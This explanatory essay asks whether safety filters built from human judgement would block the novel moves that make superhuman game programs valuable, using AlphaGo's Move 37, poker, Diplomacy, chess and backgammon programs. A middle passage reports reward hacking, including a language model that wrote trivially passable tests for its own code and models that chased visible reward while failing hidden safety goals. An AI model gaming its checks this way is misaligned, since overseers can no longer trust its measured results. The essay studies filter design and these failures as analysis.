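# Do Conservative Safety Filters Block the Novel Actions That Make Superhuman AI Valuable?

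## How a game program chooses a move, and what a safety filter checks

A safety filter checks each action an AI system proposes, then allows it, changes it, refers it to a person or blocks it. Engineers have long fitted such filters to robots and aircraft, and developers now put similar checks around language models that can spend money, run software or steer a car. Many of these checks rely on ordinary human judgement, drawn from records of what people usually do or ratings of what they think sensible. That works well while people know the task better than the system does. Once the system is better at the task, some of its most valuable actions may look like errors to people, and a filter built from their judgement may block those actions.

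Suppose a program that plays the board game Go proposes a move that the experts in the room consider a mistake, and a filter between the program and the board must allow or stop it. Stopping the move may save the game if the experts are right, but if they are wrong, it throws away the advantage that is the reason to use a superhuman program. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that had no such filter, put its audience in this position in March 2016 with Move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the move looked at first like a blunder.

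### Choosing a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Chance plays no part and both players see everything, so in principle a computer could find the best move by following every line of play to its end. But a game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*), so a program has to ignore almost all of them. The classic design has a search function, which looks ahead through moves and replies, and an evaluation function, which gives a position a numeric score. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. AlphaGo kept it and guided it with neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable numbers that training tunes until the outputs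 fit a set of examples.

The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, adjusting it each time to make the human's move slightly more probable. On positions held back from training, it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time. Such a network is a human prior, meaning a model's estimate, learned from human behaviour, of how likely a person is to take each action. The 1 in 10,000 figure often quoted for Move 37 came from this network, as Dean explains. It measures how rarely a strong human would play the move, not whether the move wins.

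The value network takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of the chance of winning from there. When it was trained on human games, it memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program had played against itself. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

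This kind of estimate assumes that both sides will keep playing as the program would. A match in July 2026 shows how much that assumption matters. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo, a leading Go program, with a two-stone head start. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), that head start gave Shin a 99% chance of winning the deciding game. Shin won that game and took the match 2–1, but had lost an earlier game with the same head start.

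Tree search joins the two networks. Before each move AlphaGo runs many simulations, each of which starts at the current board and works down through possible moves and replies. At every step the simulation takes the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, P(a) is the move's probability under the human prior, and N(a) is the number of earlier visits. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the value network scores it, and a fast, crude policy plays the game out from there. The program averages the score and the game's outcome, and records that average as the simulation's result for every move along the path. At the end, the program plays the move with the most visits.

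The bonus u(a) favors moves that humans play often, but it shrinks each time the search visits the move. A move that humans would play half the time starts with a bonus 5,000 times as large as that of a 1-in-10,000 move. After 4,999 visits, its bonus has shrunk to that of the unvisited rare move. If the popular move returns poor results, its Q falls and the search turns to the rare move sooner. The human prior therefore determines which moves the search examines first, but the program chooses its move based on the search results. Silver and colleagues found that the human-imitating network provided a better prior than a stronger network trained to win, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves.

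That stronger network came from self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. The team had a copy of the policy network play earlier versions of itself, chosen at random. After each game, the training procedure made the copy's moves more probable if it had won and less probable if it had lost, so the goal of training shifted from matching human moves to winning. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without look-ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. An earlier network that had learned only from human moves had won 11% against Pachi. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, dropped the human games and learned from self-play alone. Such a program contains no human prior, so anyone who wants to filter its moves by how human they look must train a separate model of human play.

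### What the filter checks

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, divide a safety filter into three parts. A monitor gives the proposed action a risk score. An intervention rule uses the score to decide whether to allow or replace the action. A fallback, designed only to avoid disaster, supplies the replacement. They note that a system that always used its fallback would be safe but probably overcautious and useless, so the filter should intervene as rarely as it can. A weak fallback can rescue the system from fewer situations, which forces the filter to intervene earlier and more often.

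Many filters for language models have no real fallback: they flag an output and refuse. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing can itself do damage, as when a program driving a car refuses to steer while an obstacle approaches at speed. Go has a milder version of this problem. A player may pass, but passing gives the opponent a free turn, so a filter that replaced every doubtful move with a pass would lose games that the second-best move would have won.

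Monitors also differ in what they score. A likelihood filter scores how probable the action is under the human prior. In Go, it could use the policy network's output to block any move with a probability below, say, 1 in 1,000. Some guardrails for language models similarly score a text's perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model. An approval filter scores how good the action looks to a human or to a model of human judgement. Farquhar and colleagues use a score of this kind in training, where an overseer estimates how much each action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A harm filter scores the predicted chance that the action leads to a bad outcome, which the designer has to specify first. In an example from Pandya and colleagues, the bad outcome for a shopping assistant is a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living.

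These scores are easy to confuse because they mostly agree in familiar situations. In an invented case where they differ, a program runs the pumps that fill a town's reservoir, and the bad outcome is that the taps run dry.

- On Monday it proposes to fill the reservoir in nine short bursts. No operator has ever done this, but the engineers see nothing wrong with it and the water level stays high. Only the likelihood filter objects.
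- On Tuesday it proposes to let the level fall by half and refill overnight on cheap power. Night crews have done so for years, to their managers' annoyance, and the taps have never come close to running dry. Only the approval filter objects.
- On Wednesday it proposes the usual evening run on the main pump. The logs are full of such runs and the managers like them, but vibration readings that nobody has looked at show that the pump is about to seize. Only the harm filter objects, and only if its prediction takes in the readings.

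A filter's designer must also decide how strictly to apply its score. A hard filter forbids an action whatever its expected benefit, while a soft filter penalises the action but allows it if the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. Computer Go has examples close to both. Before AlphaGo, the strongest programs used predictions of expert moves to narrow the search to a "beam" of probable ones. A strictly applied beam is a hard likelihood filter, because the search can't discover the merits of a move it never examines. AlphaGo's fading bonus is a soft filter, because the program can still come to favour a move, however rare, if it produces enough good results.

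The AI company Anthropic, in explaining the constitution it wrote for its model Claude, says that hard rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviours. It avoids using them more widely because a rigid rule can give the wrong result in a situation its writers did not foresee. Novel actions tend to create such situations, which is a reason to expect hard filters to do worst where a superhuman system has most to offer.

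### The cost of a block

A false block is the blocking of an action that would have been safe. Counting false blocks is a natural way to judge a filter, but the count treats a trivial loss and a ruinous one alike. The cost of blocking measures the loss. Write V(a) for the value of action *a*, which in Go is the chance of winning after playing it. Then

cost of blocking *a* = V(a) − V(b), where *b* is the best action the filter still allows.

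Suppose a likelihood filter in Go blocks every move that humans would play less than one time in twenty. In one game it blocks a 1-in-10,000 move that would have given a 54% chance of winning. The best permitted move gives 53.8%, so the block lowers the chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points. In another game it blocks a 1-in-50 move, also worth 54%, and the best permitted move gives only 41% because every conventional move loses a large group of stones. That block lowers the chance of winning by 13 points. The first move is 200 times rarer than the second, but blocking it does one sixty-fifth as much harm. Blocking a striking move does little harm when there is a good conventional substitute, so the fame of such moves is a poor guide to how much harm a filter would do. A buyer or designer of a filter needs to estimate the difference in value between the blocked action and the best permitted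 one.

A soft filter picks the action with the highest V(a) − w·r(a), where r(a) is a risk score between 0 and 1 and the weight *w* sets the strength of the penalty. It chooses *b* over *a* only if V(a) − V(b) is no larger than w·(r(a) − r(b)), so no single decision can give up more than *w* in value. With *w* at 3 percentage points, the filter could still have lost the 0.2 points in the first game, but not the 13 in the second. A hard filter has no such limit. The formula for the loss also assumes that the filter falls back on the best permitted move. If it passes the turn instead, the loss is V(a) minus the value of passing, which may be far greater.

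In Go, anyone with a strong program can estimate these quantities. Silver and colleagues published AlphaGo's assessment of a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, then European champion, with estimated winning percentages for the leading candidate moves alongside the human prior's probabilities. Subtracting the replacement move's winning percentage from the blocked move's gives a rough estimate of how much the block reduces the chance of winning. The difference can be negative when the program has misjudged the move it proposed, in which case the block improves the chance of winning.

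Outside games, V itself is the weak point. The score used to train a system may stand in for value without matching it, which allows reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designer would not have wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies someone else's homework to get the marks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier language models, with no training on the task, systematically earned high visible reward while falling short on safety objectives hidden from them.

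Reward hacking and real discovery can look the same. Farquhar and colleagues argue that Move 37 was good because the rules of Go specify winning perfectly, so a move that raises the true chance of winning cannot be a trick. Where the reward may be wrong, a strategy that no human understands may be a real advance or may exploit the error, and people cannot reliably tell which. In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured score rose, so blocking the trick would have looked like a large loss if the loss were computed from that score. The researchers could see that the code was poor only when they graded it with better tests that the model had not written.

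## What Move 37 was worth

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played the second game of their match in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Lee, who had won 18 world titles, had lost the first game the day before. On move 37, AlphaGo, playing black, made a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, which presses that stone towards the edge of the board. The opponent usually gets secure territory along the edge, while the player making the move gets influence over the middle.

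Whether this trade is good depends on how far the move is from the edge. Go players count lines inward from the edge, and a shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent settle along the fourth, which gives away more territory than the same move on a lower line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes an interview with David Silver, first author of the AlphaGo paper, who recalls that players learn from a very young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line. Fan Hui, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months before the game, said in a feature for Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human player would have chosen Move 37.

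AlphaGo could not place its own stones, so Aja Huang of DeepMind sat across from Lee and placed them for it. Many people therefore first took Move 37 for a slip. Silver remembers players wondering whether the operator had made a mistake, and Quartz, in *It’s not a human move*, reported that some suspected a glitch.

DeepMind's own staff did no better. Marc Lanctot, who had helped make AlphaGo, was watching in the London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker narrated the games. Lanctot told Dharna and colleagues that Baker paused, taken aback, and then said he would not expect to see such a move in a human game. The room spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be, but a person who had to approve or stop the move would have had minutes. Lee took unusually long to reply, played on, and resigned after 211 moves.

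### One in ten thousand

In a post that Google published at the end of the match, DeepMind wrote that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing Move 37, a now-famous figure based on its data. DeepMind gave the same odds for a move Lee played in the fourth game.

"A human" here means a strong online player. Silver and colleagues trained the network behind the estimate on 160,000 games from the KGS Go server, using only games by players whom the server ranked between 6 and 9 dan, the upper end of its scale. Most such players are strong amateurs, and 35.4% of the games were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. A world champion might behave differently. The main developer of KataGo, the program that Shin Jin-seo played in 2026, thinks that top professionals also find moves for particular situations that most strong amateurs would not consider, and that Move 37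 lies on the same continuum.

The estimate is also hard to check. The network's 57% accuracy measures how often its first choice matches the expert's move, which is little evidence of how accurate its probabilities are for moves far down its list. Positions from the middle of a game almost never recur, so researchers can't check those probabilities by counting how often experts played each move. To test a probability of 1 in 10,000 directly, they would have to show the same board to tens of thousands of strong players. The estimate is good evidence that the move was very unusual, but a filter with a cut-off at, say, 1 in 5,000 would rely on more precision than anyone has demonstrated.

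### How the search reached the move

If AlphaGo had simply sampled its moves from the human prior, it would have played Move 37 about once in 10,000 attempts. It played the move because its search kept a small and growing reason to look at moves that the prior rated poorly. That reason is the bonus the search adds to each move's estimated value, which Silver and colleagues give in full as

u(a) = c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)), with c = 5.

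As before, P(a) is the move's prior probability and N(a) is its visit count. The new term, N, counts the simulations that have tried any move from this position, so a move's bonus rises whenever the search tries a different move. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* that such a term makes the search try an action it has neglected, even when the current estimates favour another.

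The constant is measured on AlphaGo's value scale, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. AlphaGo resigned when the value of its best move fell below −0.8, or a 10% chance of winning. A difference of 0.1 on this scale is therefore 5 percentage points of win probability.

Now take a move with a prior of 0.0001 that the search has not yet tried. Its bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × √N, or 0.0005 × √N. The search will try it once that bonus exceeds the gap between the leading move's score and the value that the program provisionally gives to an untried move. Solving for N gives

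N > (gap / 0.0005)².

If an untried move counts as an even game, worth 0, and the leading move scores 0.1, the gap is 0.1 and the first look comes after 40,000 simulations. Other gaps give very different counts:

| Gap in chance of winning | Gap on AlphaGo's scale | Simulations before the first look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.02 | 1,600 |
| 5 points | 0.1 | 40,000 |
| 10 points | 0.2 | 160,000 |
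| 25 points | 0.5 | 1,000,000 |

According to DeepMind, AlphaGo searched about 60,000 positions a second. At one position per simulation, even the search in the last row would take about 17 seconds, and each player had two hours for the game. The search needed falls with the square of the prior, so a move ten times as probable needs a hundredth of the search for the same gap.

One visit isn't enough to get a move played, because AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The first visit halves the bonus. If the result leaves the gap unchanged, the second visit doesn't come until N is four times as large, and the tenth doesn't come until N is a hundred times as large. In the 40,000-simulation case, that puts the tenth visit at 4 million simulations. If the first results are better than the leading move's, the search returns to the move immediately, even without the bonus.

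AlphaGo's choice of Move 37 depended mostly on how it evaluated positions. KataGo's developer points out that there were no critical tactics around the move for a deep search to solve. Good players can see roughly what shapes will follow, but it is hard to judge whether those shapes will help 50 or 100 moves later. Professionals in 2016 did not have the intuition that they would. AlphaGo's value network had learned from self-play, so its evaluation of such positions did not depend on what human players believed about fifth-line shoulder hits.

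Two features of the search also help AlphaGo choose a rare move it discovers late. AlphaGo keeps the relevant part of its search tree from one move to the next and continues searching while the opponent thinks, so a rare move may collect visits before AlphaGo's turn. It also searches for longer if the most visited move and the highest-valued move differ when the search is due to end, which gives a rare move that has only just begun to look good more time to become the most visited.

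These counts only roughly describe what happened in Seoul. The constant comes from the October 2015 program, which the *AlphaGo tutorial slides* list as version 13, but Lee played version 18. The paper's settings also include a softmax temperature of 0.67, which rescales the network's probabilities before the search uses them. A temperature below 1 usually makes improbable moves even less probable. If DeepMind's 1 in 10,000 was the figure before this step, the search would have needed thousands of times as many simulations before first trying the move, and AlphaGo could have reached it in time only if the gap was very small.

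Under any of these settings, the human prior was a soft filter that could only delay Move 37. A hard cut-off at 1 in 1,000 inside the search would have ruled the move out. The same cut-off applied to AlphaGo's final choice would have blocked the move after AlphaGo's search had identified it as good.

### What a block would have cost

DeepMind's leaders have described Move 37 as the move that won the game. Silver says in the interview that it made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board "that ended up winning the game". Ten years after the match, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, called the move decisive. He writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. On these accounts, AlphaGo might have lost the game if a filter had stopped the move.

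KataGo gives a much smaller estimate of Move 37's value. According to its main developer, a recent KataGo network assigns the move a probability of about 25% before any search. The program's evaluation of the game hardly changes over Move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. In AI Sensei's earlier analysis, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made another exchange first and then played Move 37.

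If other moves were about as good, blocking Move 37 would have barely reduced AlphaGo's chance of winning. The developer gives no number, but if "about equally good" means that chance differs by at most one percentage point, blocking the move in a hundred such games would have lost AlphaGo at most one more game on average.

Hassabis's observation that the stone proved useful a hundred moves later is consistent with this. If AlphaGo had played elsewhere, the game would have taken another course, and the stone played there might have been just as useful. His observation therefore doesn't show that Move 37 was decisive. Showing that requires comparing the move with its best alternative, as the KataGo analysis does.

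Reports from 2016 also fit the smaller estimate. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, in overtime. The essay *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites experts who thought Lee was ahead for several stretches after Move 37. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis told reporters that AlphaGo was confident of winning from the midway point, which in a 211-move game is almost 70 moves after Move 37. The human assessments deserve less weight than KataGo's, since the E-Journal also reports that the commentators could not tell who was ahead.

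A better argument for valuing the move more highly is that KataGo's evaluation assumes both sides go on playing as KataGo would, whereas AlphaGo's opponent was a person with limited time. The essay calls the move a blow "in human terms". Lee spent a great deal of time on it, and in the last quarter of the game, down to one minute a move, he seemed to stumble for lack of time. A move that leads a human opponent into trouble can be worth more than a program's evaluation suggests. We can't measure how much more from one game, and this kind of value comes partly from surprise, which wears off as players get used to the move. A reader who wants to see how AlphaGo itself rated the position could start with the commentaries DeepMind released that September, which include the program's real-time assessments (American Go E-Journal, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive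 Analysis”*, 2016).

Silver also calls the move a discovery, an idea "not in the domain of human knowledge" that players have since accepted as reasonable. This claim is consistent with the KataGo analysis, because a move can be new to every expert and still be worth no more in that game than a familiar alternative. A new move can also have value beyond that game, because people who see it succeed can learn the idea and use it in other games. The cost-of-blocking formula omits this value because it covers only one decision in one game. If a filter recorded each blocked action with the program's evaluation of it, experts could study the moves afterwards, which would preserve some of that value.

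A filter that blocks moves like this one could noticeably weaken a program over a whole game, even if each block makes little difference. KataGo's developer attributes the superiority of Go programs to small gains, since they often suggest moves that are very slightly better on average than the ones a professional would consider. Human players can still occasionally out-calculate a program in a sharp fight, but it is unheard of for one to win by slowly accumulating advantages through better judgement. A filter checks every move, so the losses it causes accumulate too. Suppose it blocks 20 moves in a game and each block lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point. Each block would be hard to notice, but together they would lower the chance of winning by around 10 points. Move 37 shows that a program can choose well where human convention is wrong, but one example can't show how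 much a program would lose if it had to follow the convention. That depends on how many such moves there are and what they are worth together.

### Move 78

Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played move 78, the other move to which DeepMind gave odds of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had won the first three games and held a strong position through the first half of the fourth. Michael Redmond, the American professional who commentated in English, called the move brilliant and said it enabled Lee to win. Hassabis reported that AlphaGo followed it with a mistake at move 79. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

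AlphaGo did not detect the damage for eight moves and continued to play as though it were comfortably ahead. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes a message in which Hassabis wrote that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and then "dived on move 87".

The search rule helps explain why a program might overlook such a move beforehand. AlphaGo applied the human prior to its opponent's replies as well as to its own moves, so a reply from Lee with a probability of 0.0001 would also go untried for many simulations. The delay was longer for replies because N then counts only the simulations that reach the position just before the reply. If one simulation in a hundred reaches that position, a reply that is first tried after 40,000 visits there needs 4 million simulations in all.

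That can't be the whole explanation, though. By move 79 Lee's stone was on the board, so AlphaGo no longer had to predict it, yet the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% and the search still chose a bad reply. The trouble also doesn't seem to come only from learning on human games. When an amateur replayed the game with Leela Zero, a later program that learned entirely from self-play, it had not found Lee's move after five million simulated continuations. KataGo's developer says that precise calculation in sharp positions remains the weakest part of modern programs, although they are still better at it than people on average. Move 37 depended on judging a quiet position, which AlphaGo did well, while move 78 required the precise calculation at which it was weaker.

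A likelihood filter that blocked Lee's move 78 could have lowered his chance of winning by tens of percentage points, since AlphaGo estimated that chance at about 30% even after the move, and he went on to win. Part of that difference came from AlphaGo's error at move 79, because a better reply would have made Lee's move less valuable. DeepMind gave move 78 the same probability as Move 37 in game two, so any likelihood filter based on those estimates would have allowed both or blocked both. Blocking move 78 would probably have prevented Lee's only win of the match, while blocking Move 37 would have reduced AlphaGo's chance of winning very little.

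## Moves experts thought wrong or too risky in poker, Diplomacy, chess and backgammon

Programs for other games have also won with play that experts advised against. An expert may object to a move because it is rarely played, bad, or risky, and a move can be one of these without being the others. In backgammon, for example, the play that experts had neglected turned out to be the safer one.

### Very large bets in poker

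In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, shares up to five face-up cards with the opponent, and bets in up to four rounds. "No-limit" means a player may bet all their chips. Each player started every hand with $20,000 in chips.

Professionals size their bets by the pot, which is the money already bet in the hand. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, wrote that humans typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus could bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. Players call a bet larger than the pot an overbet. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown recalls that many top players had ignored very large overbets because they associated them with bad players who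 go all in for no reason. Jason Les, one of the four professionals who played Libratus, told GeekWire that you don't often see bets of 250 or 500 percent of the pot. According to a news report in Financial Advisor, such betting by a human would be reckless and, in the long run, expensive.

A simplified hand shows why they can work. Suppose the pot holds $100, all the cards are out, and the bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent's hand beats only the worthless one. If the bettor bets B dollars, the opponent has to call with probability 100 / (100 + B) to stop bluffs from making a profit. On average, the unbeatable hand then wins

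100 + B × 100 / (100 + B).

A $100 bet wins $150 on average and a $1,000 bet wins about $191, but only if the bettor bluffs at the right rate. For a bet of B dollars, bluffs should make up B / (100 + 2B) of all bets, which is a third at $100 and 48% at $1,000. A player who makes the huge bet only with the unbeatable hand will soon win just the $100 pot, because the opponent learns to fold. A player whose huge bets are bluffs much more than 48% of the time loses money to an opponent who always calls. Brown likewise says that the play needs "the right balance of hands". The professionals could therefore have been right about the bad players they had watched but wrong about overbets in general.

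The example also shows a gap in the cost-of-blocking formula. A $1,000 bluff wins $100 ten times in eleven and loses $1,000 once, so it earns nothing on average. Giving up the hand also earns nothing, so by the formula, blocking one bluff does no harm. But if the filter blocked every such bluff, an observant opponent would fold to all the large bets, and the unbeatable hand would win $100 instead of $191 on average. When players hide information from each other, the value of an action depends on what the player would have done with other cards. The formula misses this because it counts each decision separately.

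Libratus won an average of $14.70 per hand, or 0.147 of the $100 big blind (a forced bet). Over 120,000 hands, that came to about $1.8 million. The p-value was 0.0002, so luck is a poor explanation.

Nobody played a second match with overbets removed, so it is unknown how much of the $14.70 came from them. Sandholm and Brown also credit the program's ability to balance about ten bet sizes, where humans manage one or two. Dong Kim, who did best of the four, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* that Libratus even mixed its bets in situations where he had thought mixing made no sense. There is some evidence that overbets in particular are useful. The experts said after the match that they would use them more, and Brown says overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

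Before the match, the developers had tried something close to a likelihood filter. They played Libratus's precomputed strategy against Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program, and it lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, give or take 15. They then adjusted the strategy for the last two betting rounds, partly by removing actions it gave a low probability, and it won by 18, give or take 21. The ranges overlap, so the gain may be luck. The developers thought that removing rare actions helps against opponents who never adapt, but makes a player more predictable and so easier to exploit. They left this step out of the last two rounds of the full program. The probabilities came from Libratus's own strategy, so the test doesn't show what a filter based on a human prior would have done.

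### Two folk rules

Pluribus, a later program by the same researchers, plays six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm (2019) trained it by self-play without human data, so its strategy is a fairly independent check on the rules that players teach each other.

One rule among human poker players is not to limp, which means to enter a hand by matching the big blind instead of raising. The exception is the player in the small blind, who has already put in half the amount. Pluribus tried limping early in its training but gradually dropped it except in the small blind, which confirms the human rule.

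Another rule is not to "donk bet", or open a betting round after ending the previous one with a call. Carnegie Mellon University notes that most players avoid it and see it as weak. The opponent bet last and will often bet again, sometimes as a bluff, so a player who waits can collect that bet and may then raise. But sometimes a new shared card helps the caller's likely hands much more than the opponent's. The opponent may then stop betting, so waiting gains nothing. Pluribus makes donk bets far more often than professionals do.

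A hard filter that enforced both rules would have reduced Pluribus's winnings by almost nothing by banning limps and by an unknown amount by banning donk bets. Playing five professionals at a time, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25. That is less than two standard errors above zero, even after a statistical correction that removes some of the luck. In a separate experiment, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. These results are good evidence that Pluribus was profitable, but they are too imprecise to measure the value of one kind of bet.

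### Abandoning home in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers on a map with 34 supply centres. Each centre supports one army or fleet, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the version without talking, they can signal their intentions only through those orders. In 2022, Meta introduced Diplodocus, an AI for this version trained by self-play with a penalty for straying from a model of how humans play.

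Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, Meta's program for the full game, described Diplodocus's strategies to Dharna and colleagues. Experts usually play Germany as a land power because fleets can't defend it well. Diplodocus built fleets and used them to attack Scandinavia, which left Germany's western front weak and made the plan depend on France not attacking. Most French players held back because they thought a German navy was no threat to them. Zijlstra calls the strategy extremely effective.

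In one game Diplodocus, playing England, gave up its entire homeland. A power can build new units only in its home centres, so experts consider it vital to defend them. Diplodocus later fought its way back in and ended in an extremely strong position.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested two versions of the program Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had six humans and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. In an unfinished game, a player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. The scores add up to 100%, so the average is about 14%. Diplodocus-High, which stayed closer to human play in training, averaged 27%, and Diplodocus-Low averaged 26%. The highest-rated human among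 those with at least five games averaged 25% over 13 games. According to the paper, the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus outperforms the best humans.

The margins of error are certainly too wide to judge the German navy. Each version played 50 games, so it would have played Germany about seven times. The standard error of 4 points over 50 games implies that single-game scores had a standard deviation of about 28 points, so the average over seven games would have a standard error of nearly 11 points.

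Bakhtin and colleagues also had three experts review games without knowing which program was playing. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, but they disagreed sharply about Diplodocus-Low. One called it exceptional but thought it risked everything too often for tournament play. Another called it very strong. The third called it very weak because it often abandoned its own position for "questionable adventures" that generally failed. Each expert saw different games, seven per program, which may explain part of the disagreement.

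Zijlstra has adopted part of the approach. When attacked, he now heads for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of defending his home centres first, and he says this helped him match the program for a long time in one tournament. But he still won't copy the full German opening, which commits everything to one alliance before he knows who is friendly. Experienced players learn to wait, which makes their results more consistent. He suspects the opening would improve his average, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done very well in.

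### A higher average with a wider spread

That reluctance need not be a mistake. Take two invented openings. The cautious one scores 20% in every game. The bold one scores 60% in four games out of ten and nothing in the other six, for an average of 24%. The bold opening is better on average, but a player who uses it may have to wait a long time to see the benefit:

| Games played | Chance that the bold opening is behind |
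|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 50 | 16% |
| 100 | 9% |

The bold opening is better for a player who cares about their total score over hundreds of games. If the player needs at least 15% in the next game to reach a final, the cautious opening is better because it always qualifies, while the bold one qualifies 40% of the time. If reaching the final required 50%, only the bold opening would give any chance.

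How much a filter loses by blocking a move depends on the goal. Blocking the bold opening lowers the average score by 4 points, but if the measure is the chance of reaching the final at 15%, the same block gains 60 points. Anyone judging the filter has to decide what V stands for before counting its losses, because a filter that looks overcautious by average score may be doing what its user wants.

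Real scores weakly support the idea that Diplodocus was less consistent. The most frequent human player averaged 22% over 57 games, with a standard error of 3 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 23 points between games, compared with about 28 for Diplodocus. Rounding in the published standard errors could account for much of the difference.

Sandholm and Brown describe Libratus as risk-neutral, meaning that it maximises its average winnings and ignores how much they vary. This suited a match of 120,000 hands, in which a full $20,000 stack was about 1% of the final margin, and the professionals didn't have to pay their losses. Someone playing a single evening with their savings would have good reason to bet differently.

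Dharna and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning favours high expected reward, whereas people often give more weight to the worst outcomes. But a preference for consistent results does little to justify the old poker convention against overbetting. Professionals play so many hands that the range of outcomes from any one bet matters much less to them, provided they keep enough money in reserve. They also began to overbet more after seeing Libratus do it, which suggests that they had been missing a good play.

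### Chess and backgammon

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Chess players learn to count material, with a pawn worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. When they sacrifice material, it is usually for a gain they can calculate, such as checkmate. AlphaZero became known for giving up pawns and pieces for longer-term advantages, such as more active pieces or an exposed enemy king. Losing a pawn lowers its value network's estimate of the game's expected result only if the loss makes winning less likely.

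Great players had made long-term sacrifices before, so AlphaZero's were less unusual in chess than playing Germany as a naval power was in Diplomacy. The usual objection was that they were too risky. But in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost six. A player who was gambling would probably have lost more often. The sacrifices may have been much safer for AlphaZero than for a person, who could easily lose track of the plan 20 moves later. The results don't show how many of the wins depended on the sacrifices.

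In backgammon, the program replaced a risky convention with a safer play. Each player moves 15 checkers around a track of 24 points by rolling two dice, and landing on a lone opposing checker "hits" it, sending it back to the start. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, experts used the 1 to "slot", moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. If the opponent didn't hit it, they could add a second checker next turn and hold a valuable point. But 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit it, and a hit sets the checker back 20 steps.

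TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s and trained by self-play, preferred to "split" with the 1, moving one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point. This leaves each checker alone, but so near the start that a hit sets it back only a step or two. Tournament players tried the split and did well with it. Within a few years slotting had disappeared from tournaments, although it returned for the 2-1 roll in 2006. A likelihood filter trained on games from the 1980s would have steered the program towards the riskier play, slotting.

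Backgammon also has a way to estimate a move's value separately from the rest of the game. In a rollout, a program plays the position many times after each candidate move and compares the average results, though any weakness in the program's play affects the comparison. According to rollouts of a 100-game series in 1998, TD-Gammon lost 0.050 points a game through errors in moving checkers, while its opponent, the champion Malcolm Davis, lost 0.183. TD-Gammon still lost the series by 8 points. It had wrongly doubled the stakes in one game and lost 32 points there, so even 100 games were too few for better checker play to decide the result.

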